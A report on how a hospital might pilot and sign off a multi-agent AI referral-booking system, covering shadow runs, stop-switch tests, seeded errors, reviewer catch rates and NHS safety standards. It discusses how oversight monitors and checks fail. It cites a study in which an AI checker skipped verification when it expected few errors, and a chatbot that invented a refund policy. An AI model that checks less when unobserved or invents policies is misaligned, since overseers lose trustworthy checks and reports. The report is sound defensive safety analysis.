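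Heavy human review protects patients during that pilot, but it stops some faults from appearing. Suppose the cancer clinic has no routine slots, so when a referral is wrongly marked routine, the booking component cannot find a slot and closes the referral one time in ten. Without review, 40 wrong ratings would reach the booking component, and the chance of seeing at least one closed referral would be over 98%. If a clerk corrects 36 of the ratings first, four get through, and the chance drops to 34%. The hospital would probably finish the pilot without learning of the fault, which would affect patients once the clerk's review ended.

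To avoid this, the hospital can run a second copy of the system in shadow mode during the pilot. The copy would receive the same letters but none of the clerk's corrections, and would book into its own simulated calendar, so closing a referral there would harm nobody. The hospital can later reduce review for one low-risk type of referral at a time, looking first for the faults that appeared in the uncorrected copy.

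## Tests of the safety mechanisms

The hospital's plan includes a stop switch. When a clerk pressed it in the test environment, all four components halted within eight seconds. But the live booking component runs on the calendar supplier's server, and nobody connected the switch to that component. If staff pressed stop during the pilot, the other three components would halt while the booking component worked through the ratings already in its queue. The checker would be off by then, so nothing would check those bookings, and stopping only part of the system could do more harm than leaving it all running.

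### Designed, installed and shown to work

At sign-off, a safety mechanism should count as working only if someone has shown this by triggering it in the pilot's own configuration and recording what happened. Describing it in the plan or installing it in the live system is not enough. The hospital's switch does not meet this requirement until staff connect the booking component and repeat the test.

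It is good to start testing on a copy of the live system, but the connection being tested may differ between the copy and the original. The hospital can repeat the important tests in the live system, using made-up patients, reserved calendar slots and letters addressed to its own office.

Tests of safety mechanisms seem to be uncommon. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered requirements such as security, performance and resilience, and most of those covered security. They add that current agent frameworks rarely let testers simulate partial failures, such as a tool that stops responding. Private companies may test more than open-source projects, but a buyer should ask to see their test records.

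Test results also go out of date. In Srivastava's framework, a failed test cancels the credit from an earlier pass, and no test counts after 180 days. A software update should end that credit sooner, as it does for a shadow run.

### Seven mechanisms

The hospital would set the figures in the last column from its own plan. Those below assume a pilot of 25 referrals a day.

| Mechanism | What it prevents | How it can fail | Test and pass condition |
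|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on actions and volume | One fault affects hundreds of patients | The count returns to zero after a restart | Send 30 referrals and restart after the tenth; exactly 25 go through |
| Human approval | A wrong urgency or booking takes effect | The reviewer approves without reading, or the booking changes after approval | Plant wrong ratings in ordinary work; reviewers correct at least the share the plan assumes |
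| Independent check | An error passes because its own component cannot see it | The checker has the same blind spot | Plant errors of each kind; the checker holds enough of them and few correct bookings |
| Alarm | A fault continues unnoticed | The message goes to a mailbox nobody reads | Trigger it on a Friday evening; a named person responds within 15 minutes |
| Stop switch | Harm continues after someone finds a fault | It reaches only some components | Press it under load; no component acts after 60 seconds, and staff can account for every referral |
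| Fallback to the old process | Patients wait while the system is off | Staff no longer have the time or practice | Switch off on a busy morning; staff clear the day's referrals by the next evening |
| Rollback | Wrong bookings stay in place | It restores the calendar but not the letters | Undo 20 test bookings; calendar, letters and records agree, and later changes by staff survive |

These mechanisms also depend on each other. Suppose an alarm fires at 10:00, a clerk notices it at 10:06 and presses stop at 10:07, and the last component halts at 10:08. If the booking component handles a referral every 20 seconds, it makes 24 bookings in those eight minutes, nearly a full day's volume. A faster switch would save at most one of the eight minutes, while a limit of five bookings in any ten minutes would cap the total at five. The test should therefore time the interval from the alarm to the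 last action of any component.

A human reviewer who approves the system's output also needs the power to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must have both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to do something about it. Otherwise, the organisation has made people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. A clerk at the hospital might notice that a letter mentions cancer but have permission only to release or hold the booking, not to change its urgency. The tester should check that each correction reaches the calendar.

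### Work in progress when the system stops

To book an appointment, the booking component uses three systems in turn to reserve the slot, send the letter and update the referral record. If it stops after reserving the slot, the patient has an appointment she doesn't know about.

The system's own log may not show whether an action took place. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a gate that checks whether an agent's final request matches the one a reviewer approved, and records its permission before the request goes out. That record can survive a crash even though the outside action never happened. In the hospital, a log entry marked "released" would not prove that the appointment is in the calendar. After a restart, the patient may have no appointment if the system relies on the log, or two if it ignores the log and repeats the step.

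Wang compares the problem with contactless transit cards. When a passenger pulls a card away too early, the card system discards the unfinished data and restores the previous state. The hospital can't take back a letter it has already posted, so it needs a list of unfinished referrals and someone to work through it. To test this, staff could interrupt ten made-up bookings before the slot is reserved, ten between the slot and the letter, and ten between the letter and the record. The test passes if, after a restart, each of the 30 patients has either one appointment with a matching letter or a place on the list. The tester has to check this against the calendar and the outgoing post.

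The gate in *ZeroGate* also ties each approval to one exact action. If a clerk approves an appointment for Tuesday at ten, but another patient takes the slot and the booking component picks a date three weeks later, the earlier approval should not cover the new date.

Rollback can restore a system's records without undoing their effects outside the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a separate kind of problem and suggests measuring the remaining effects and their cost. If staff restore yesterday's calendar, the wrong bookings disappear, but a patient may already have taken a day off work, and an urgent patient may have waited an extra day. The hospital should record what its rollback can't undo and keep the pilot small enough that staff can repair those effects by telephone.

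### What seeded tests measure

In a seeded test, staff put known unsafe cases into the system and measure containment, the share that its safeguards stop before they take effect. If the safeguards stop all of 59 planted cases, the binomial calculation used for shadow mode supports containment of at least 95%. Srivastava calculates that if 1% of ordinary cases are unsafe, a team would have to watch 7,211 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least 59 unsafe ones.

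The tester decides how many unsafe cases to plant, so the result doesn't measure how often they occur in real work. It also doesn't measure how often the safeguard blocks good cases, since a checker that held every booking would stop all 59 planted cases.

Suppose the hospital's checker stops 95% of unsafe bookings but also holds 5% of correct ones. If 1% of 1,000 bookings are unsafe, it holds 9 or 10 unsafe bookings and about 50 correct ones, so about five in six holds are false alarms. Staff who see that many false alarms may start releasing bookings without reading them. The hospital can measure how often the checker holds correct bookings by running it over the 1,880 referrals that the system and the clinicians both called routine. Those referrals can't show whether the checker would stop a rare kind of error that they don't include.

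A containment figure applies only to the mix of errors the tester planted. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

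*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds the same weakness in language models that check AI-written clinical notes. They are particularly bad at detecting omissions, and none of the five kinds of remedy tested made detection usable. The hospital should therefore report the detection rate for omissions separately. If it plants 50 wrong values and 9 omissions, a checker that catches every wrong value and no omissions scores 85% overall but would not stop the hoarse patient's booking.

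Pooling several checkers would catch more errors, as it did for Litvak, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each of three checkers independently objects to 5% of correct bookings, and the system holds a booking whenever any of them objects, it holds 14% of correct bookings.

The checker's instructions can also affect how much it checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer financial drafts to check, a tool for looking up one line at a time, and a stated error rate. The reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of cases, switching from none to nine somewhere between stated error rates of 2% and 5%. It caught no errors with no lookups, 32% with one and all of them with nine. The instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, which may have encouraged this behaviour. Still, a checker that expects many errors during a test and few in the pilot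 may pass the test and then check nothing. The hospital should use the pilot's exact instructions for the seeded test.

### Review capacity: 300 and 1,644 cases a day

The containment a system needs depends on its volume. In Srivastava's synthetic example about refunds, one action in 100 is unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the organisation accepts an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Its staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions they review.

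With *V* cases a day, a share *q* of unsafe actions, containment *d* and a loss *l* for each escape, the expected yearly loss is

*L* = 365 × *V* × *q* × (1 − *d*) × *l*

If *A* is the accepted loss, the required containment is 1 − *A* / (365 × *V* × *q* × *l*), or zero if that figure is negative. Staff who sample cases at random can achieve 85% containment only up to 600 cases a day, the most they can review. Above that volume, containment falls to 0.85 × 600 / *V*.

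| Cases a day | Yearly loss with no control | Containment needed | Containment from sampled review | Yearly loss with sampled review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $219,000 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 1,644 | $1,200,120 | 75% | 31% | $827,820 |

At 300 cases a day, the loss would stay within the limit even without review. A pilot at that volume would go well and seem to confirm that review works, since staff would catch 85% of unsafe actions. At 1,644 cases a day, the same staff with the same skill would catch 31%, and the loss would be nearly three times the limit. Passing at the pilot's volume therefore does not show that the system would pass at a larger one. The current arrangement keeps the loss within the limit up to about 921 cases a day. Doing so at 1,644 would take at least 1,451 reviews a day.

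Srivastava compares several other designs at 1,644 cases a day. If every refund must wait for approval, nothing unsafe skips review, but the queue grows by 1,044 cases a day. An audit after payment contains nothing because the money has already gone. Even if the organisation recovers half of what the audit finds, it loses about $1.01 million. Automated checks that send doubtful cases to staff contain 72% and have the highest net value of the designs, but the remaining loss of $333,033 is 11% over the limit. Reducing the volume to 1,400 cases a day brings that design within the limit, as does a $100 cap on each refund if the cap halves the loss per escape.

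These figures rest on assumed inputs, two of which matter a great deal. The first is that 1% of actions are unsafe. If the rate were 2%, the yearly loss at 300 cases a day would be $438,000, and even the pilot would need 32% containment. A seeded test could not reveal that the assumed rate was wrong. The second is that the accepted loss stays at $300,000 while the volume rises more than fivefold. An organisation could argue that the benefits of a larger service justify a higher limit. If the limit rose in proportion to volume, the system would need no containment at either scale. That may be reasonable for refunds, but the organisation should decide it before expanding, and a hospital would find it harder to defend five times as many delayed cancer patients.

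Srivastava's framework also limits how far pilot results can be applied at higher volumes. If staff catch 59 of 59 planted cases at 300 a day, the result earns no credit at 1,644 a day unless someone has justified and evaluated the transfer. In one example, with 1,451 reviews a day and a 15% reduction for the change of scale, the credited loss is $434,826, so the organisation has to extend the pilot. The 15% is a guess, but some reduction makes sense because busier reviewers are likely to catch less.

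### How often reviewers catch AI errors

The 85% in the refund example is an assumption, and recent experiments often find much lower rates. This matters well beyond hospitals because many deployed systems depend on human review. In a survey of 86 such systems, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the visible checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed the defect in just 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for a test. Time was a better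 indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so longer review may not by itself catch more defects.

Doctors can miss errors when they review AI drafts. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians checked 18 draft replies to patients, four of them with planted errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error.

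A wrong suggestion can also make a reviewer less accurate than she would be alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Few hospitals would use a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, but a pilot that begins with a run of good results could build trust in the same way.

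Training does not remove the effect. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. Those who received some deliberately flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial did not measure how much it helped.

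Other results for human review are better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. One likely reason is that people checking dictation can compare the text with a recording or a fresh memory of what was said. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, five of six physicians removed a procedure that the AI had invented, while the least experienced left it in. This was a single error, so it is weak evidence of how often physicians catch such errors.

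Reviewers thus seem to do well when they can compare the output with something independent, and badly when they have only a plausible result. Like the automated checker, the hospital's reviewer should therefore rate the urgency of the original letter before she sees the system's rating. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that another aid, an assistant that links its findings to passages in court documents, raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and shortened most parts of the review by 24–34%. The reading component could similarly highlight the sentence behind each fact it extracts. The reviewer would still have to read the rest of the letter, because the component cannot highlight a remark it has overlooked.

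The hospital must also measure its reviewers' performance. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording how often reviewers accept a wrong output, how often they change a correct one, how long they take, how much they agree with each other, and how many cases they cannot resolve. The first two measurements would supply the missing values of *c* and *o* in the earlier calculation of how many urgent patients wait too long.

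Planting errors at too high a rate would make the reviewers look better than they are. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) finds that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one study, individuals missed more than half when targets made up 10% of the items, and combining more people's judgments raised the miss rate. The urgent patients whom the hospital's system marks routine make up 2% of referrals. Planting 59 errors at that rate would take 2,950 letters, or 118 days at 25 a day. Planting them at 10% would take 590 letters, which is more practical, but the hospital should treat the catch rate as optimistic.

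### Choosing cases and limiting the workload

One reply to these experiments is that organisations ask people to review too much, and reviewers would catch more if they saw fewer, better-chosen cases. The arithmetic supports part of this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each needs must fit within the reviewers' available hours. Suppose the hospital's reviewer has two hours a day and needs four minutes per letter. She can review 25 letters in 100 minutes, but 80 would take 320, so she would have to skip most of them or spend only 90 seconds on each.

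The hospital might not notice the decline, which Reid and colleagues call oversight saturation. They warn that it can set in long before a failure gets through. At 80 referrals a day, the system would wrongly mark about 16 urgent patients as routine every ten days. If the reviewer catches 85% of them, she corrects about 14 and misses two or three. If haste cuts her catch rate to 40%, she corrects about six and misses about ten. A manager who counts only corrections would think the system had improved.

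*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews and 125 proposed actions, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when every action was sent to the reviewer, compared with 42% when only 64% of actions were sent. The model assumes the fatigue that produces this result, and two-thirds of its actions were dangerous, far more than a hospital would see. The simulation shows that more review can make a system less safe if reviewers tire in this way, but only a study of real reviewers could establish how much review is too much.

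According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Perplexity and Anthropic both say that users who see many confirmation requests begin to approve them without scrutiny. Some platforms therefore use different levels of review. OpenAI's Operator, for example, asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

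Choosing which cases people review can make better use of their limited time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which people detected more problems when they were sent selected cases than when they spread the same effort over every case, though the experiment did not involve ordinary software review. When 80 referrals arrive in a day, the hospital's reviewer has time to check 30. If she picks them at random and catches 85% of the errors she sees, containment is 32%. If the system sends her the 30 most doubtful letters, and these contain 80% of the errors, the same catch rate gives 68% containment.

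The 80% is the weak point in this argument. In the hoarse patient's case, for example, nothing indicated that the system's rating might be wrong. The hospital can check the figure by counting in its existing log how many of the 40 missed urgent patients the selection rule would have sent to a reviewer. The reviewer should also keep some of her time for letters that the rule did not pick. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food assistance, supports combining the two kinds of review. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 17 jurisdictions to the error target, and adding ordinary review raised that number to 25.

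The hospital does not need to rely on the selection rule in the first pilot. At 25 referrals a day, the reviewer can read every letter with 20 minutes to spare and mark which ones the rule would have sent her. If the rule picks nearly all the letters she corrects, the hospital has reason to test it at a higher volume. If it picks only half, the service cannot grow beyond 30 referrals a day without more reviewers.

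## Rules for sign-off and studies of its effect

By this stage, the hospital has a shadow log, a hazard analysis and records of its safeguard tests. Few people could judge all of this evidence, so several will each have to approve a part. If they all sign a single page that reads "approved for pilot", the clinical director may assume that the engineers tried the stop switch on the live booking component, while the engineers assume that the calendar supplier did. The pilot could then be approved without anyone having tried the switch.

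### What each signature attests

The hospital can prevent this by putting a specific statement above each signature, one that could turn out to be false.

| Role | Statement | Reason to refuse today |
|---|---|---|
| Domain lead, a senior clinician | With the planned review, the errors are tolerable in this work | The system marks 40 of 100 urgent patients routine, and nobody has measured how many the reviewer catches |
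| Engineering lead | We tested this exact configuration as a whole | The stop switch does not reach the live booking component |
| Safety lead | The hazard record contains everything our analysis and tests found, with an owner for each item | The record covers component failures but not the lost remark about cancer |
| Operations lead | Staff can run the system, stop it and do the work without it | Nobody is on call on Friday evenings |
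| Legal or ethics lead | The pilot respects patients' rights over their data and care | The hospital has not decided what to tell patients |

The fifth signature is required only where the system affects people's rights, so a change to game search could be approved without it. The safety lead states only that the hazard list includes everything the testers found, because no such list can be complete.

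*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for statements about the reliability of AI agents in banks. A profile is a claim that an agent works reliably with a specified degree of autonomy, in a specified setting, for specified kinds of action and under specified controls. Each important entry also gives its source (a measurement, the live configuration, a signed document or the word of a named owner) or shows that it has none. If a policy limits an agent to reading data but its login also lets it write, the profile must show the conflict.

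These labels would help the hospital's engineering lead. In the shadow-mode study of a monitor for AI agents, the program never read the setting that was supposed to turn enforcement on, so an engineer who relied on the documentation would have signed a false statement. To write "measured" beside the entry, the engineer would have had to try turning enforcement on and see whether it worked.

The form by Hsu and colleagues is a working draft, and they report no evidence that banks make better decisions with it. Three of the six authors are affiliated with MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, and the scheme includes a benchmark. The labels are useful even without the rest of the scheme and take almost no effort to add.

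#### Who signs for the handoffs

Even if the hospital gives each component an owner, the handoffs between components may have none. In *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, Iyer (2026) argues that, of the failures nobody is assigned to catch, the worst occur where one team's uncertain output enters a system that treats it as fact. Her main public example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that averaged people's yearly income, treated the average as their actual income in each fortnight, and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. Similarly, the urgency component treats the general practitioner's guess of "reflux" as a diagnosis.

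Iyer's evidence is limited because she scored model teams against invented scenarios and did not observe real teams. Her result also depends on the assumption that teams running AI agents have no named owners for these boundaries, and it disappears when she reverses that assumption. Even without her scores, the hospital should name an owner for each handoff, and the engineering lead should not sign until those owners have reported their tests.

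Permissions also have to be checked for the system as a whole. Hsu and colleagues point out that one agent may retrieve data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, so the group can do something that no member is allowed to do alone. In the hospital, no single component may have permission to discharge a patient from the waiting list, but if the booking component reports "no slot" and another program closes referrals without a slot, the two together have discharged her. Signing off four separate permission lists is therefore not enough, and the engineering lead has to sign for what the assembled system can do.

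### Approval, advice and veto

The organisation running the pilot must seek and answer an adviser's opinion, but can go ahead against it. The pilot cannot start without each approver's signature. A veto holder can stop the pilot, but may have no duty to approve anything. The hospital might ask a patients' group for advice, require approval from the five leads, and let any clinician on the ward veto the pilot for that day.

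Anyone whose approval is required can block the pilot by not signing, so each added approver makes a delay more likely. If each approver has a 90% chance of responding within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all of them respond in that time is 59% with five approvers and 35% with ten. People whose knowledge is useful but who are not responsible for a separate part of the evidence should give advice instead. The hospital should publish its response to that advice, since otherwise the project team can ask for it and then ignore it.

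One more person has to accept the residual risk, because none of the five statements covers whether the pilot is worth its risk. In the hospital, that person might be the medical director. This person needs the authority to delay the pilot, shrink it or pay for more reviewers. It should not be the project manager, who has promised a launch date, or the safety lead, who would be judging her own hazard record.

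The medical director needs a number and a description of the harm. Suppose the pilot runs for 60 days at 25 referrals a day. About 75 of its 1,500 referrals will be urgent, and at the present miss rate the system will mark 30 of these as routine. If the reviewer catches 85% of them, four or five urgent patients will wait too long. If she catches 40%, it will be 18. A director who has to sign beside "between 4 and 18 delayed urgent patients" will probably ask why nobody has measured the reviewer. (Whether anyone should have the power to accept a serious risk with no working mitigation is a separate matter.)

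The hospital cannot pass this decision to the software. Iyer cites a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

### What the NHS standards require

England's health service has required something close to the safety lead's signature since 2009. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, a manufacturer of health software must manage clinical risk through a proportionate process, keep safety documents and have an appointed clinical safety officer throughout development. The current versions, 4.2 of DCB0129 for manufacturers and 3.2 of DCB0160 for care organisations, date from 2018.

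According to NHS England's consultation questions, officers review potential risks, make sure somebody manages them before deployment, and give clinical sign-off that staff can use the technology safely. Officers must currently be registered health or care professionals, such as clinicians or social workers.

This covers the safety lead's statement and part of the domain lead's. It does not specify who attests that the tested configuration is the one going live, or that staff could cope if the system stopped. The consultation asks whether the standards should define a supporting role for the officer and clearer responsibilities for related roles. It also asks whether they should extend to connections with other suppliers' systems and to risks that pass from one system to another. The hospital's untested stop switch is a problem of this kind, because the booking component runs on the calendar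 supplier's server.

The standards are less legally binding than their wording suggests. NHS England says that, for now, health and care bodies must "have regard to" them. Parliament has since replaced "have regard to" with "must comply" in the law behind such standards, effective July 2025, and allowed the duty to cover IT providers, effective February 2026. The 2018 versions of the two standards do not use these powers, but NHS England expects future revisions to do so.

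Eleven focus groups reviewed the standards for NHS England between January and July 2025. All supported keeping them mandatory, and all found important gaps, including AI governance and complex interactions between systems. Meeting the current standards therefore does not show that anyone has looked for emergent risks. The hospital's safety officer would have to look for them on her own initiative and add that work to the hazard record.

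Banking has a gap in its rules too. Hsu and colleagues note that the guidance American bank regulators issued in April 2026 on managing model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank that wants to pilot a multi-agent system has to decide for itself whose approval it needs.

### Criteria written before the results

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule of setting pass marks beforehand to every stage of introducing medical AI. The harness is a software layer that checks every request to an AI component against the component's registered limits. A system passes through four phases: tests of each component, a silent run, a study in which clinicians keep control, and monitored use. Each move between phases requires acceptance criteria set in advance, named clinical and technical owners, a rollback procedure and a record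 of unresolved risks.

Success in one phase does not authorise the next, so registering a component does not permit its live use, and a good silent run does not by itself justify showing the outputs to clinicians. Similarly, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for a review of minimum performance and risk thresholds as part of an explicit go/no-go decision.

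Xu and colleagues also want the whole chain validated separately, because components that passed their own tests may assume different patient populations or time windows. For example, the hospital's urgency component might have been tested only on adults' letters, but receive a child's letter from the reading component.

The plan is an architecture with a worked example from osteoporosis care. Xu and colleagues say that its nine components are a specification, not validated modules already in use, so it offers no evidence about outcomes. The plan requires someone to record the unresolved risks but does not say who decides that they are tolerable. The hospital should specify who does, because otherwise the clinical owner may assume that the technical owner has accepted a risk that was only correctly recorded.

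### What an approval covers and when it ends

The signatures apply to the system that the signatories examined. Hsu and colleagues take this to be a particular deployment, whose identity includes the model and version, the surrounding software and its settings, the tools, the login permissions, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and the time when all of these were in force. For a system of several agents, it also includes how they are connected, what each may delegate and how permissions pass between them. The same product poses a different risk when it can write to live records than when it can access only test data.

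A profile has an end date and a list of changes that cancel it sooner. These include a new field of use, a more consequential kind of action, the loss of a critical control, new ways for agents to delegate to each other, and a model change that could alter the tested behaviour. Smaller changes may need only partial retesting.

Separate signatures make partial renewal possible, because the hospital can work out whose statement a change has made untrue:

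| Change | What lapses | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model in the urgency component | Domain and engineering approval | The shadow count of urgent cases and the end-to-end tests |
| Engineers reword the reading component's prompt | Engineering approval, until the tests show no loss of accuracy | A replay of fixed letters through all four components |
| The booking component gains a tool that cancels appointments | All five | The hazard analysis, safeguard tests and staff drills |
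| Practices begin to send letters in a new file format | Engineering approval | The tests of the first handoff |
| The hospital adds a specialty | Approval for that specialty only | Its shadow run and staffing plan |
| The reviewer's daily hours fall from two to one | Domain and operations approval | The count of letters she can review and errors she catches |
| The safety lead leaves | Safety approval | A reading of the hazard record by her successor |

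In every row, the medical director must also confirm that she still accepts the residual risk. In the Toronto kidney study, a difference in file format alone accounted for nearly all of the fall in the model's score, even though file format looks like the least important entry.

One change can also affect several components. Xu and colleagues propose treating any change to a model, prompt, knowledge base or rule set as a new version, and having developers identify everything that depends on it before release. If the hospital's reading component and checker use the same language model, a new version of that model means the earlier tests of both no longer count, including the test of how well the checker catches the reading component's errors. Hsu and colleagues apply the same principle to banks that build many agents on a shared platform. If the platform's approval fails, so does the approval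 of every agent that relies on it.

#### Changes that nobody announces

A list of changes that cancel a sign-off works only if someone notices when one occurs. Iyer notes that providers can update a model without notice, and cites measurements showing that the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023. She therefore recommends a change detector instead of a record of changes.

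The hospital could build a simple check by running the same 50 letters through the system every night. If an update altered 5% of ratings at random, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 changed. The hospital must first find out how many ratings differ between two runs of an unchanged system, because language models can give different outputs for the same input. It should also include difficult letters, since an update is more likely to alter a doubtful rating than an obvious one.

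An end date protects against changes that even this test would miss, such as a gradual shift in the kinds of letters that practices send. Hsu and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which approval ends automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on new evidence. That suits a pilot, because a hospital whose staff have no time to renew the approval is probably not watching the system closely either.

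### What compliance figures show

No published trial seems to have compared AI pilots with and without a formal sign-off. The nearest evidence from the NHS concerns an earlier step, whether the required assurance takes place.

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues asked 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025 what digital technologies they used and whether these met the two standards. They describe both standards as mandatory, so an organisation must not buy a technology without the manufacturer's assurance or deploy it without its own assurance. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that 204 organisations replied and 178 of them supplied at least some data, covering 14,747 deployments. More than 10,000 of these deployments, about 70%, had no documented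 assurance. In the median organisation, 25.6% of technologies were fully assured.

The true figure could be worse, because 61 of the 239 organisations gave no usable data and some may not have known what they were running. It could also be somewhat better, since a hospital may have assessed a product and lost the file. A rule requiring sign-off does not guarantee that it happens. If sign-off prevented half of serious failures where it took place, but took place in only 30% of deployments, the rule would prevent about 15% of serious failures.

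The study examined documents, so it cannot show whether the missing assurance harmed patients, or how many. Comparing incidents in assured and unassured products would not show this either, because hospitals with complete files may also have better-trained staff, report more of their incidents, and give the most attention to products that were already dangerous.

According to BMJ Group (2026), the same four researchers conclude in a follow-up that NHS organisations are "systematically failing" to comply. They call for central assessment combined with local risk management, a professional workforce of safety officers, and regulators with the power to enforce the rules. Central assessment would avoid some repeated work, since hundreds of hospitals would not each have to examine the same product from scratch. But a central assessor cannot know that one hospital's stop switch fails to reach its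 calendar, so each hospital would have to remain responsible for its own configuration, staffing and fallback.

#### How to test a sign-off

A direct trial of sign-off would have to be large. If 5% of pilots without sign-off led to a serious incident and sign-off halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 pilots in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No hospital runs that many, and researchers running a national trial would have to persuade some hospitals to start pilots without sign-off.

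A hospital can instead test whether its signatories notice flaws in the files they review. Someone outside the project could prepare a mock file for a similar system and plant ten flaws in it, such as a test result from an older version, a hazard without an owner, a fallback plan that depends on a clerk who has left, and a limit on missed urgent cases that somebody relaxed after the shadow run. Each signatory would review the file in the usual time. If the five signatories find nine of the flaws between them, the process can detect some errors. If they find only two and all sign, the hospital has learned, without putting a patient at risk, that the process missed most of the flaws.

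People read more carefully when they know that a file is a test, so a study using test files would overstate how well sign-off finds flaws. It would also show only that sign-off finds flaws in documents. To conclude that sign-off makes patients safer, we must assume that those flaws would have led to harm, which is easier to defend for a stop switch that does not work than for a missing date.

### Objections to sign-off

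#### Routine signing

A busy clinical director may sign whatever arrives. Hsu and colleagues address this problem among staff who approve an agent's individual actions. If the log shows that people accept nearly everything immediately, the profile must describe the agent as less supervised than its settings indicate. Evidence of real review includes how long people take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they catch wrong proposals inserted by a tester.

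The same signs are harder to interpret for the approval of whole pilots, because there are few pilots. A director who has approved ten in a row may be careless, or the teams may have withdrawn weak proposals before they reached her. Even a signatory who refuses 26% of proposals on average would approve ten in a row about one time in twenty. The hospital would learn more from what she changed, because removing a specialty, asking for another test or lowering the daily limit would show that she had read the file.

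Written criteria make it harder, though not impossible, to sign off without checking the evidence. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that run AI agents, warns that approvers without objective standards make inconsistent decisions. A director can approve the statement "performance is acceptable" without opening the log. She is more likely to open it if the statement is "the upper bound on missed urgent cases after review is 2%", because she has to find the figure and anyone can check it later.

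#### Responsibility that nobody feels

When five people must sign off, each may rely on the other four to catch problems. If each has a 30% chance of spotting a certain flaw when reading the file carefully, five careful and independent readers would find it 83% of the time. If each reads less closely because others are reading too, and the individual chance drops to 5%, the group would find it only 23% of the time. A single reader who knows she alone is responsible, and spots the flaw 60% of the time, would do better than those five inattentive readers.

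These percentages are invented, but they show why separate statements are useful. If five people sign after reading the same summary, an error in it misleads them all. Before signing, the operations lead should watch staff stop the system, and the engineering lead should compare the live versions with the tested ones. But naming an owner for each part creates a new weakness, because a problem that spans two parts may have no owner. The leads should therefore meet once before they sign and follow a few difficult referrals, such as the hoarse patient's, from letter to appointment.

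#### Delay that invites bypass

Approval can also be so slow that people avoid it. AWS warns that heavy processes delay routine work and that staff bypass them in emergencies. It gives no figures, and the NHS study does not establish why so many products lack assurance. The concern is still plausible, because a project team that has to wait six weeks to correct a misspelt instruction will be tempted to correct it without approval.

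The usual advice is to match the level of approval to the risk. The focus groups that reviewed the NHS standards widely supported stricter requirements for riskier products, and AWS divides changes to an agent into three tiers. Small wording changes and logging settings need only automated tests. New tool connections and restructured prompts also need a colleague's review. A new model, a new category of tool, a change to the guardrails or an increase in autonomy needs approval from several people, including the technical lead and the business owner. The automated tests come first in every tier, so reviewers don't spend time on changes that fail them.

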